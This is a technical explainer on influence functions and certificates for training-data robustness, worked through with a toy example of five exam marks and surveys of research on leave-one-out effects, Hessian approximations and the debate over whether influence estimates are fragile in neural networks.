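# Influence functions and certification: estimating and proving the effect of training data

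## Two kinds of answer to what a training example did

Influence functions and certificates are two ways to find out how a machine-learning model depends on its training data. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if its developers retrained it with one example removed or given a different weight. A certificate is a proof that a stated property of the model holds under every change of a given kind to the training data, such as the removal of any ten examples. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) traces influence functions to the robust statistics of the 1970s and their use on neural networks to 2017. Certificates that cover training data are newer, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) still describes them as under-explored compared with proofs about altered inputs.

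People have different questions about the effect of training data. An engineer may be looking for the mislabelled example behind a bad output. A company may have to delete a customer's data on request. An economist may worry that a finding depends entirely on a handful of survey responses, and a security team may suspect that someone has planted material in the training set.

### What training does

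A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that give a low loss, which is a score for how badly the model's outputs fit the training examples.

The smallest possible case is a model with one parameter, θ. Suppose a pupil has earned marks of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11 out of 20, and the model predicts that the next mark will be θ. If the loss is the average squared distance between θ and the five marks, it equals (θ − 5)² + 10, which is lowest at θ = 5, the average of the marks.

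Computers usually reach such a minimum in steps. Each step moves against the gradient, which is the slope of the loss at the current parameters and points uphill. Here the gradient is 2(θ − 5). At θ = 8 it is 6, and a step of a tenth of that size leads to 7.4. The gradient there is 4.8, so the next step leads to 6.92. Every step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 5. Large neural networks learn in much the same way, but each step usually uses the gradient on a small batch of examples.

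The loss in this example is convex, which means a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. A convex loss has no local minimum higher than its global minimum. This one also has a single lowest point, so training ends in the same place wherever it starts, and "the model without the 11" refers to exactly one model.

If the model instead predicts a × b, the product of two parameters, it is about the smallest network with two layers. The pairs (1, 5) and (−1, −5) both predict 5 and reach the lowest loss, 10. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the prediction is 0 and the loss is 35, so the straight line test fails and the loss is non-convex. The gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves, even though (0, 0) is not a minimum.

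In this toy example, every minimum gives the same prediction. In real networks, by contrast, even the random seed can significantly alter how much an example matters, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. According to *IMU* (2025), a paper on making models forget data, convexity makes influence functions well defined for linear models, but their behaviour on the non-convex losses of deep learning "remains poorly understood".

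### Three questions that sound alike

The leave-one-out effect of a named training example is the change in a prediction when the developers remove that example and retrain. Removing the 11 lowers the average of the marks from 5 to 3.5, so its leave-one-out effect on the prediction is −1.5. Removing the 5 leaves the average at 5, so its effect is zero. The group effect is the same measure for a named set of examples removed together.

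A different question is how much damage removing *any* k examples could do. Nobody names the examples in advance, so the answer, the worst-case removal effect, has to cover every possible choice. With k = 2, the worst choice is the 5 and the 11, whose removal lowers the prediction to 3, a change of −2. The 5 belongs to the worst pair even though removing it alone doesn't change the prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the same thing on a larger scale, in groups of related examples whose joint effect is much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

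One can also fix the conclusion and ask how many marks would have to be removed to change it. If 10 is the pass mark, the model predicts a fail. Removing three marks can raise the average to 8 at most, but removing four, all except the 11, makes the model predict a pass, so the minimum removal count is 4. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, study this number for linear regression, where the conclusion is usually whether some treatment has a positive or a negative effect. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) compares this severe standard with two older ones: the influence of a single sample, and the bootstrap, which tests how an analysis holds up when it loses samples at random.

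The third question is how much someone could change the prediction by replacing k examples with arbitrary ones. This is the natural question about data poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model does. Swapping the 2 for a 20 raises the prediction to 8.6. Swapping the 3 for a 20 as well raises it to 12, so two replacements are enough to produce a pass, which took four removals.

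Even that answer depends on marks being capped at 20. Without a cap, replacing the 2 alone with a 27 would raise the average to exactly 10, and a larger number could raise it as high as the attacker liked. For this reason, statisticians say that least squares, the method of minimising squared distances, has a breakdown point of zero. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker's replacement points lie within fixed limits, because the problem it addresses would otherwise have no bounded answer.

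Mixing up neighbouring questions leads researchers to misdiagnose why influence methods disagree. The methods often rank the same training examples quite differently, and researchers tend to put this down to approximation error. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation on a regularised logistic regression that classifies small images of clothing. The model is convex with a unique minimum, and they could compute the effects accurately. Ranking examples by the effect of removing them still gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight, so a better approximation would not have reconciled the two.

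### Estimates and certificates

An estimate should be close to the true answer, but there is no guarantee of how close. An influence function estimates a training example's effect from gradients and curvature at the trained model, without retraining.

A certificate starts from a perturbation set T(D), the collection of altered versions of the original training data D that the guarantee must cover. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues state the goal as proving that, for every D′ in T(D), the training procedure M produces a model M(D′) with property P. For example, P might be that the model still classifies a certain scan correctly, and T(D) might contain every version of D with up to k examples removed. Their guarantees assume that the starting parameters, the order of the examples and settings such as step size stay the same, so a certificate covers only one training recipe.

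A method that makes such claims is sound if it declares a property true only when the property is true, and complete if it confirms every true property. A sound but incomplete method never gives false assurance, though it may fail to prove something that holds.

In the example of the five marks, removing any two leaves a prediction between 3 and 6.67, so a bound that gives exactly this interval is tight. The interval from 2 to 11 is also sound, because all five marks lie within it and so does the average of any of them. But it is too loose to rule out a pass, even though removing two marks never produces one.

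An even cruder argument is that marks run from 0 to 20, so the prediction must lie between 0 and 20. This bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but gives no new information. How useful a bound is depends on what its user wants to know. For someone who cares about the pass mark of 10, the interval from 2 to 11 is no more useful than the one from 0 to 20, because both include passing and failing marks. For someone who awards a prize at 16, the interval from 2 to 11 is enough to rule the prize out.

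Published work also contains vacuous bounds. In 2026 experiments by Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, existing sound methods certified a test accuracy of 0% in every setting. The proofs were valid but did not rule out an attacker making the model wrong on every test case. The researchers attribute this to the datasets being smaller than those the older methods had been tested on. Their own method is complete as well as sound, but this limited its scale. The experiments used only models with a single linear layer, and on a dataset of 100 training points the solver could establish the exact worst case within an hour only for fewer than six flipped labels.

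### Why one set can refute and a long search cannot prove

Suppose an analyst claims that no removal of 1% of the data would overturn a result. A single counterexample, called a witness, refutes this claim. A witness is a specific set of examples whose removal overturns the result, as checked by retraining. It doesn't matter how the analyst found the set, even if it was a lucky guess.

Influence estimates are very good at suggesting where to look. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021) use them to pick out a suspicious set of observations, then rerun the original analysis without it. The resulting change is a lower bound on the worst-case removal effect, since removing the worst set must change the result at least as much. In a study of microcredit in Mexico with 16,500 observations, they found that removing a single one reversed the sign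 of the estimated effect on household profit. The rerun is enough to establish this, without further theory. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) argues that a false alarm does little harm if the analyst is willing to rerun the analysis once, and that the failure to worry about is an approximation that makes the result look more robust than it is.

Robustness cannot be proved this way. A search that finds no witness may have missed one, and finding a witness of a given size does not rule out smaller ones. For example, a witness of 40 examples proves that the minimum removal count is at most 40, but showing that it is at least 40 requires a proof that covers every smaller set.

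Published research has confused the two kinds of answer. In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins (2023) re-examined a political science study of incarceration in the American South after the end of Jim Crow. The study had used software by Broderick and colleagues, and reported that at least 19% of the data would have to be removed to change the result. But the software does not guarantee that it finds the smallest such set, and Freund and Hopkins found that removing less than 6% was enough. It remains unclear how much lower the true minimum is, because none of their algorithms could prove a useful lower bound for this dataset.

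The obvious remedy is to try every set, which is easy for the five marks because they contain only ten pairs. But a dataset of 400 examples contains about 1.05 billion sets of four. Broderick and colleagues calculate that checking them all would take over 33 years at one second per analysis. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) calculate in *Finding Most Influential Sets* that, even at a microsecond per set, checking every set of 10 among 100 examples would take roughly 200 days. Checking every set of 11 would take about four and a half years.

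A proof must therefore cover all the sets together, without checking them one at a time. Some problems have enough structure to do this exactly. For an average, it is enough to sort the marks and drop the largest or the smallest, and Konrad and Kuschnig give a fast exact method for finding the worst set in regressions that estimate a single coefficient. But Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that computing exact robustness to changed labels is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They compute lower and upper limits on the robustness instead.

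### The dispute

The dispute between the two approaches is mostly about what someone who has to act should rely on. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) writes that influence functions "do not certify robustness", but in the same passage defends them as a principled first way to ask which examples support a prediction. Researchers who work on estimates make similar concessions. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), a paper on estimating group effects, warns against treating influence estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples, especially when the consequences are serious. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without selected material and found that the examples their methods flagged were relevant on average but did not always contain the property in question.

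*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution's distinctive contribution is explanation, and that it should be judged by whether it improves decisions about what data to train on. An estimate can meet that standard without proving anything about the worst case.

Both attitudes make sense for the five marks. The leave-one-out effects correctly identify the 5 and the 11 as the pair whose removal would lower the prediction most. Adding their effects predicts a fall to 3.5, but the true figure is 3, and the estimate gives no indication of this error. The interval from 0 to 20 always contains the true figure. A teacher planning next week's lessons would use the 3.5. An examiner who suspects that somebody has deleted marks on purpose could not safely use it, and the interval is too wide to help.

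## How an influence function estimates the effect of one example

Influence functions began as a way to judge statistical estimators. In 1974 Frank Hampel described an "influence curve", which shows how far an estimate moves when an observation at a given value gains a tiny amount of weight. The curve is an unbounded straight line for an average, but it is bounded for a median. Louis Jaeckel of Bell Laboratories had reached much the same idea in an unpublished 1972 memorandum, which called it the "infinitesimal jackknife". Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) credit both men in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*.

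Statisticians of the 1970s and 1980s mostly applied such tools to small regressions, in one case with 24 observations and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to modern machine learning, largely by reducing the computation they required. One test used logistic regression, which turns weighted sums of features into probabilities, to recognise handwritten digits. The model had 7,840 parameters and was trained on 55,000 images. Koh and Liang picked a test image that the model misclassified, took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The estimates closely matched the actual changes in the test image's loss.

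### Deriving the formula

Suppose each training example i has a weight wᵢ, and training minimises the weighted sum of losses w₁ℓ₁(θ) + … + wₙℓₙ(θ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. In ordinary training every weight is 1, and setting wᵢ to 0 removes example i. Because wᵢ can also take any value between 0 and 1, removal can be treated as a gradual change and analysed with calculus.

At the minimum the total gradient is zero. If gᵢ stands for the gradient of ℓᵢ there, then

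w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ = 0.

This condition holds for any weights, so a slight change in wᵢ must leave the left side at zero. The change has two effects on it. It adds more of gᵢ, and it also moves the minimum, which alters every gradient at a rate that depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. These effects have to cancel:

gᵢ + H(dθ/dwᵢ) = 0, so dθ/dwᵢ = −H⁻¹gᵢ.

Removal lowers the weight by 1, which reverses the sign. The estimated change in the parameters is therefore H⁻¹gᵢ. To estimate the change in some other quantity f, such as the loss on a test example, take the product with the gradient of f:

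estimated change in f = ∇f · H⁻¹gᵢ.

All signs below refer to removal, so a positive value for a test loss means that removing the example would raise the loss and the example was helping. (Koh and Liang measure the effect of adding weight and average the Hessian over the n examples, so their formula has a minus sign and a different scale.)

For the marks 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11, the loss on a mark m is (θ − m)², and the total loss is lowest at θ = 5. The gradient for the 11 is 2(5 − 11) = −12. Each mark contributes 2 to the second derivative of the total loss, so H is 10. The estimated effect on θ of removing the 11 is therefore −12/10 = −1.2, while the true effect is −1.5.

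In the formula, the gradient gᵢ measures how hard the example pulls on the parameters. The 5 equals the prediction, so its gradient is zero. The inverse Hessian measures how far a given pull moves the parameters, which is less when many other examples hold them in place. Multiplying by the gradient of f then keeps only the part of that movement that affects the test case.

Koh and Liang show why the middle term, the inverse Hessian, is needed. Without it, in a model that tells 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 looks helpful for recognising a test image of a 7, though many are harmful. In another experiment, they trained a model to predict hospital readmission on data with only four young children, three of whom had been readmitted. The model misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these misjudged children, each of the four children in the training data had an estimated influence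 30 to 40 times that of the next most influential patient. The record of the child who had not been readmitted improved the prediction, while the other three records made it worse.

### What the derivation assumes

The first assumption is that training has reached a minimum, since the derivation starts from a total gradient of zero. The second is that H has an inverse, which is false even for the tiny network that predicts a × b. Its minima form a curve on which a × b = 5, and moving along the curve leaves the loss unchanged. At (1, 5) the second derivatives are 250 for a, 10 for b and 50 for the pair, so the determinant is 250 × 10 − 50² = 0 and H has no inverse. Large neural networks commonly break both assumptions, which affects what the estimate measures.

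The loss must also be smooth. Koh and Liang tried the formula on a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner, and the formula considerably overestimated the effects of removal. When they rounded the corner slightly for the calculation, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true changes.

The formula is exact only for an infinitesimal change in weight. If the 11 has weight w, the minimum is at (14 + 11w)/(4 + w). Lowering w from 1 to 0.9 moves the minimum to 4.878, and the formula predicts 4.880. But the formula assumes the slope stays at 1.2, its value at full weight, when it actually rises to 1.875 as the weight falls to zero.

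### The Newton step

The slope steepens because the 11 also makes the prediction harder to move. The influence function removes the 11's gradient but keeps its contribution to the Hessian, H. A Newton step corrects this by using the Hessian of the remaining examples. For the marks, that Hessian is 8, so the step gives −12/8 = −1.5, which is the true answer.

With squared loss, the Newton step is exact if the model's prediction is linear in its parameters, because the second derivatives then do not depend on θ. Otherwise the curvature usually changes as the parameters move, as it does in the a × b network, and a single step ignores this change. Koh and colleagues therefore split the error of an influence estimate into the gap between the estimate and the Newton step and the gap between the Newton step and retraining. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets and removed groups of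 0.25% to 25% of the examples. The Newton step was very accurate on most of the datasets where they computed it, so most of the error lay in the first gap.

The plain estimates were usually too small, sometimes by a lot, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. This pattern isn't guaranteed, because Koh and colleagues used artificial data to construct groups for which the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs.

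The test loss is also curved, which adds another source of error. Suppose the next pupil's mark is 9. The test loss is (5 − 9)² = 16, with gradient −8, so the influence estimate for removing the 11 is −8 × −1.2 = 9.6. The true rise is 14.25. Replacing −1.2 with the correct shift of −1.5 raises the estimate to 12, and the remaining 2.25 comes from the curve of the test loss.

### Rescaled influence functions

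A Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for every set of examples. As a compromise, *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes computing the Newton step for each example separately and adding the results to estimate the effect of a group.

In generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, the Newton step takes little more work than the influence estimate. The Newton step for one example is its influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. Leverage runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly an example's features let it pull the fit towards itself. In logistic regression it equals p(1 − p) × xᵀH⁻¹x, where x is the example's feature vector and p is the predicted probability. Each of the five marks has a leverage of 2/10 = 0.2, so an influence estimate of −1.2 gives a Newton step of −1.2/0.8 = −1.5.

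| Estimated change in the prediction | Removing the 11 | Removing the 5 and the 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Rescaled influence function | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Newton step | −1.5 | −2 |
| Retraining | −1.5 | −2 |

Rescaling can also change the order of examples. An example with an estimate of 1.0 and leverage of 0.5 rises to 2.0 and overtakes one with an estimate of 1.2 and leverage of 0.1, which rises to 1.33. This is one reason ranking by removal and ranking by extra weight can disagree, as Li and colleagues found.

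Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on logistic regressions for images, emails and sound recordings. For images and sounds, a pretrained network first converted each item into an embedding, a list of 512 or 2,048 numbers. The email models used word counts. The researchers removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, chosen at random, by similarity or by high estimated influence, and compared the predicted effects with those measured by retraining. The plain estimate was usually too small, while the rescaled one stayed close to the true effect and to the Newton step. In a task of telling cats from dogs, the plain estimate did not even rank the groups reliably.

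The rescaled estimate's advantage over the plain one depends on how much data there is per parameter. On film reviews, the two estimates agreed when examples far outnumbered parameters, and the plain one got worse as the researchers cut the dataset down. Strong regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, also brought the estimates closer, because the penalty adds curvature that remains when examples are removed. The rescaled estimate still had visible errors on the sound recordings and on some of the smaller sets of reviews. All the tests used logistic regression, and Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect the method to be a secure defence against data poisoning.

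They also prove a theorem. For a removal of up to k examples, it limits the gap between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step to

k²η(1 + 2C)(ε + C·G·δ).

Here C is large when some example has leverage close to 1, and G is the largest gradient of any example after adjusting for curvature. The terms δ and ε measure how much different examples act on the same directions, and η measures how strongly the quantity of interest depends on any example's direction. The theorem applies only when k is at most 1/(2δC).

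The theorem does not bound the distance to retraining. With squared loss, this does not matter for a prediction that is linear in the parameters, because the Newton step is exact. The experiments use logistic regression, where a gap between the Newton step and retraining remains and needs a separate bound.

The five marks are a hard case for the theorem because they all act on the same parameter. With k = 2, the largest value allowed, the limit is about 5.2, while the actual gap for the 5 and the 11 is 0.5. In high dimensions, examples tend to act in nearly unrelated directions, so δ and ε are small and the theorem is more informative.

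### Approximating the inverse Hessian

A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too large to invert directly. Koh and Liang avoid forming the matrix. For each test example, they solve Hs = ∇f for a vector s, and the estimate for any training example is then s · gᵢ. An iterative solver can find s using only products of H with a vector, and for a single training example such a product takes about as much computation as a gradient. On the digits, 10 runs of 5,000 steps, with one randomly drawn image per step, were enough for accurate estimates. But *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) reports that such solvers often need thousands of steps. The alternative is to replace H with a matrix that is easier to invert.

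A common replacement for the Hessian is the damped Gauss–Newton matrix, which *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) uses for language models, among others. The Gauss–Newton part keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs and drops the curvature of the outputs as a function of the parameters, which can be negative. At the minimum (1, 5) of the a × b network, the Gauss–Newton matrix equals the Hessian because the errors on the five marks sum to zero. At (0, 0), where gradient descent can get stuck, the Hessian has curvatures of 50 and −50, but the Gauss–Newton matrix is zero.

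Damping adds a constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal so that an inverse exists. This makes the formula usable at (1, 5), where λ = 1 gives an estimated effect of −1.195 for removing the 11, almost the same as the −1.2 of the one-parameter model. But λ = 260 halves the estimate to −0.6. In practice researchers tune λ, so the size of an influence score partly depends on their choice.

The next shortcut ignores the curvature between layers. In the a × b network, each parameter is a layer. Ignoring the curvature of 50 between them leaves only 250 and 10, which are easy to invert, but the estimate becomes −2.4. This method calculates the whole correction for each layer as if the other were fixed, so it counts the correction twice.

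Even one layer's block of the Hessian may be too large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces the block with two matrices of a million entries each, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. K-FAC assumes that the inputs and gradients are statistically independent, so it misses, for example, input patterns that produce both high activations and large errors. A refinement, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's directions but corrects the amount of curvature in each one.

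Hong and colleagues measured how much these steps worsen the estimates on tiny networks that classify handwritten digits, retraining about 5,000 times for each setting. They scored each method by how well it ranked the effects of leaving out half of the training data. More accurate matrices generally gave better scores, with the full Hessian at or near the top and K-FAC at the bottom. But the size of the matrix error was a poor predictor of the loss in score. After 10 passes through the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix accounted for under 4% of the total matrix error but about 72% of the total loss in score. After 1,000 passes, that step caused only about 5% of the loss, and the largest share, 47%, came from ignoring curvature between layers. The experiments did not cover transformers, the networks behind language models.

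*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) bounds the error of damped EK-FAC and shows that it depends only on how well the method estimates the curvature in each direction. The proof assumes that EK-FAC has the directions right, but Hong and colleagues found that these become less accurate as networks get deeper.

TRAK, a popular method for large models, works with compressed gradients instead. It first replaces the network with a linear approximation around the trained parameters. It then multiplies each example's gradient, a list of d numbers, by a random matrix to obtain a list of only k numbers, and applies the leave-one-out formula for linear models to these short lists. If φᵢ is the short list for training example i, φ that for the test example, and Φ the table of all the training lists, the score is

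ℓ′ᵢ × φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ,

where ℓ′ᵢ is the slope of the loss on example i with respect to the model's output. The full formula also divides by one minus leverage, the same correction that Rubinstein and Hopkins add, but TRAK's developers found that leaving it out made little difference to their results. TRAK also averages over several trained models and shrinks small scores towards zero.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the three main steps for models with fewer parameters than training examples. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. The linear approximation can add an error as large as the effect itself, but it still tends to separate strong influences from weak ones.

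Random projection can destroy that separation. It shrinks an example's influence on a copy of itself to about k/d of its original size, but its influence on an unrelated test point only to about √(k/d). Keeping 1% of the dimensions divides the first by about 100 and the second by about 10. In a simulation with 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues compared a weak self-influence (5th percentile) with a strong influence on an unrelated point (95th percentile). The self-influence was 1.66 times as large in the true effects, 1.11 times as large when k was half of d, and only 0.42 times as large when k was a tenth of d. In that last case, TRAK would rank many unrelated examples above relevant ones.

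### Proven error bounds

For smooth problems with a well-defined minimum, the error of the plain estimate has a proven limit. Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, show that the distance between the estimated parameters and the retrained ones is at most

2A²Bδ².

A bounds the size of the inverse Hessian and is large when the loss is nearly flat in some direction. B grows with the number of parameters and with how quickly the Hessian changes as the parameters change. It equals 1 for a linear model with squared loss. δ bounds how much the removal can shift the average gradient and the average Hessian. The bounds A and δ must hold across the whole region of parameters under consideration, and the theorem applies only if δ is small enough.

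Writing the marks as fractions of 20 and letting θ range from 0 to 1 gives A = 0.5 and B = 1. When any one mark is removed, δ is 0.4, so the limit is 2 × 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.08, or 1.6 marks. The largest actual error is 0.3 marks. When two are removed, the limit is 6.4 marks and the largest actual error is 0.8 marks. When three are removed, δ exceeds 1 and the theorem no longer applies.

The limit on the error holds for every set of k examples at once, so in small, smooth problems an influence estimate and this theorem can together prove bounds on the effect of removing any k examples. For a fixed k, the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n as the dataset size n grows, and at least as fast as 1/n² if every example's gradient stays below a fixed size. The faster rate matters because the effect of removing one example usually shrinks like 1/n. If k is a fixed share of the data, such as 10%, δ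 need not shrink, and the theorem may never apply, however large the dataset.

The number of parameters is a more serious obstacle. Rubinstein and Hopkins estimated that, for least squares on random data with n examples and d parameters, the theorem covers removals of up to about n/d² examples. Their own theorem covers up to about n/√d. With a million examples and 100 parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first theorem covers the removal of 100 examples and theirs covers 100,000.

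For logistic regression and other models whose loss is convex but not quadratic in the parameters, Koh and colleagues bound the difference between the Newton step and retraining. The bound grows with the square of the number of examples removed, the square of the largest gradient and the rate at which the Hessian changes. It is inversely proportional to the cube of the smallest curvature, including regularisation, so halving that curvature makes the bound eight times as large. *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2019) extends the linear estimate with further derivatives and gives error bounds computable from similar constants. These also depend on the cube of the upper limit on the inverse Hessian. When the loss is nearly flat in many directions, such bounds can be far too wide to use even if the estimate is good.

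## What influence estimates measure in neural networks

The influence formula describes how the lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss moves when one training example is given slightly less weight. A neural network's loss has many low points, and developers usually stop training before they reach one. The formula still produces a number for such a network, but researchers have disagreed since 2020 about what that number estimates.

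### How networks break the assumptions

A network's loss usually has no unique minimum, so the result of retraining depends on where it starts. Suppose a model with two parameters predicts a pupil's mark as a + b × (hours of study). The training data contain one pupil who did no study and scored 2, and another who studied for an hour and scored 6. Training ends at a = 2 and b = 4, which fits both marks. Without the first pupil, any a and b that add up to 6 fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent ends at the perfect fit nearest to its starting point. From (0, 0), a "cold start", it reaches (3, 3), which raises the predicted mark for a pupil who does no study from 2 to 3. From the trained model at (2, 4), a "warm start", it doesn't move, so the prediction stays at 2. The influence estimate is 0, which matches the warm start, because the first pupil's gradient is zero at (2, 4).

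Early stopping adds a second complication. Suppose training on the marks 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11 stops at θ = 6, before reaching the minimum at 5. Training to completion without the 11 gives θ = 3.5, which is 2.5 lower. But finishing the training with the 11 included would have lowered θ by 1, so removing the 11 accounts for only 1.5 of the drop.

The Hessian also causes problems, because most of a network's curvatures lie close to zero and some are negative. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports a smallest curvature of about −5 in an image classifier whose regularisation was only about 10⁻⁴. Damping would have to exceed 5 to make every curvature positive, and it would then outweigh the real curvature in most directions.

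Finally, developers draw a model's initial parameters at random and shuffle the training examples, so two runs on identical data produce different models. The difference between a model trained with an example and one trained without it therefore reflects this randomness as well as the example's effect.

### The fragility dispute

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the estimates on networks of many sizes. The estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. They were highly imprecise on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their quality also depended on the regularisation, the architecture, the method of approximating the inverse Hessian and even the choice of test example.

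*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) replied that the estimates accurately measure something other than the effect of retraining. The paper splits the mismatch with retraining into five parts. Three come from differences in what the two procedures compute: retraining usually starts from scratch, has no damping to hold the parameters near their old values, and continues the training that early stopping cut short. The other two are approximation errors, one from replacing a curve with a straight line and one from solving the linear system only roughly.

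Their alternative target is the proximal Bregman response function. If θˢ stands for the parameters at which training stopped, the response to removing example i is the move from θˢ to the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σⱼ Dⱼ(θ, θˢ) − (1/n) ℓᵢ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term penalises changes to the model's outputs on the training data. Dⱼ is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex curve and its tangent. If the model's output on example j moves from yˢ to y, and Lⱼ is the loss as a function of that output, then

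Dⱼ = Lⱼ(y) − Lⱼ(yˢ) − Lⱼ′(yˢ)(y − yˢ).

With squared loss, this is (y − yˢ)². The second term rewards a worse fit to the removed example, and the third, which corresponds to damping, penalises moving the parameters. Without the second term, θˢ would be the minimum by construction, no matter how early training stopped.

In the marks example, suppose training stopped at θ = 6 and there is no damping. Removing the mark of 11 then means minimising 5(θ − 6)² − (θ − 11)², which has its minimum at θ = 4.75, so the response is −1.25. The influence formula at θ = 6 gives −1. Full retraining gives a larger change, −2.5, mostly because it also finishes the training.

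To test the idea, Bae and colleagues trained several kinds of network, deleted 20 random training examples one at a time, and compared the estimated changes in test loss with three alternatives. These are the correlations for networks that classify handwritten digits:

| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
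| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 deletions, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.4 in either direction, so the figures for retraining are mostly compatible with no relationship. The last column is much stronger evidence, although rank correlations were lower for some networks (0.52 for LeNet and 0.76 for ResNet-20). In a small language model, early stopping contributed most to the mismatch with retraining. Stronger regularisation reduced all five parts of this mismatch, while removing more examples sharply increased the error from the linear approximation.

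This result shows that the algorithms compute a well-defined quantity, but whether it is the right one depends on the user's purpose. Bae and colleagues argue that it is suitable for finding mislabelled or influential examples, and that the effect of extra training is a nuisance anyone would want to exclude. However, a company that must delete a customer's data and will retrain from scratch needs to know what retraining would do. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) adopted the reinterpretation for large language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) still uses it to justify the damped Gauss–Newton matrix.

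*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the metrics and procedures behind the fragility finding because its cause remained unclear. That same year, Schioppa and colleagues proposed that the cause is parameters drifting apart during retraining. They first proved that the lack of convexity matters less than people had thought. If the Hessian is invertible at a point where the gradient is zero, then a slightly altered loss also has a zero-gradient point nearby, and the influence formula approximates the parameter change needed to reach it. However, retraining is not guaranteed to end there. A change at one step alters all later steps, and their upper bound on the distance between the original and altered runs grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates, which scale each step.

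The a × b network shows how small differences can grow. Near (0, 0) the total loss curves downwards along the line a = b. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from (0, 0) along this line by about 1.5. Two runs that start a millionth apart, on either side of (0, 0), are about 58 millionths apart after ten steps, and they end at opposite minima. The network makes the same prediction at both minima, but a large network may make different predictions at different minima.

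Schioppa and colleagues looked for this in BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to classify sentences, and in a ResNet trained on small photographs. They kept the order of the data and every other random choice fixed. They then lowered the weight of one training example by a hundredth, continued training, and measured after each step how well the influence estimates correlated with the actual changes in loss on 16 test examples. They did this for 32 training examples and repeated the experiment 25 times for BERT and 9 times for the ResNet. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then quickly fell and stayed around zero, while for the ResNet it started lower and declined steadily.

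They concluded that influence estimates can predict only the effect of a short period of further training. The estimates can still help correct wrong predictions. For each wrong prediction, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the test case's correct label, and trained for at most 50 more steps. With BERT this corrected far more errors than relabelling random examples did, but with the ResNet it raised the success rate by only about 2%.

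### Influence on a distribution of models

If the same data can produce many different models, "the model without this example" is ambiguous. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats the model from each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. An example's influence is then the difference between the distributions with and without that example in the training data.

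There are several ways to measure that difference. Mean influence is the change in the average output, which researchers already estimate when they average over several runs. Other measures are the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. These measures can rank training examples differently. In a small regression experiment, the example whose removal most changed the average prediction at one test point was not the one with the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing the example with the largest Wasserstein influence shifted the average only modestly but made the prediction vary much more from run to run.

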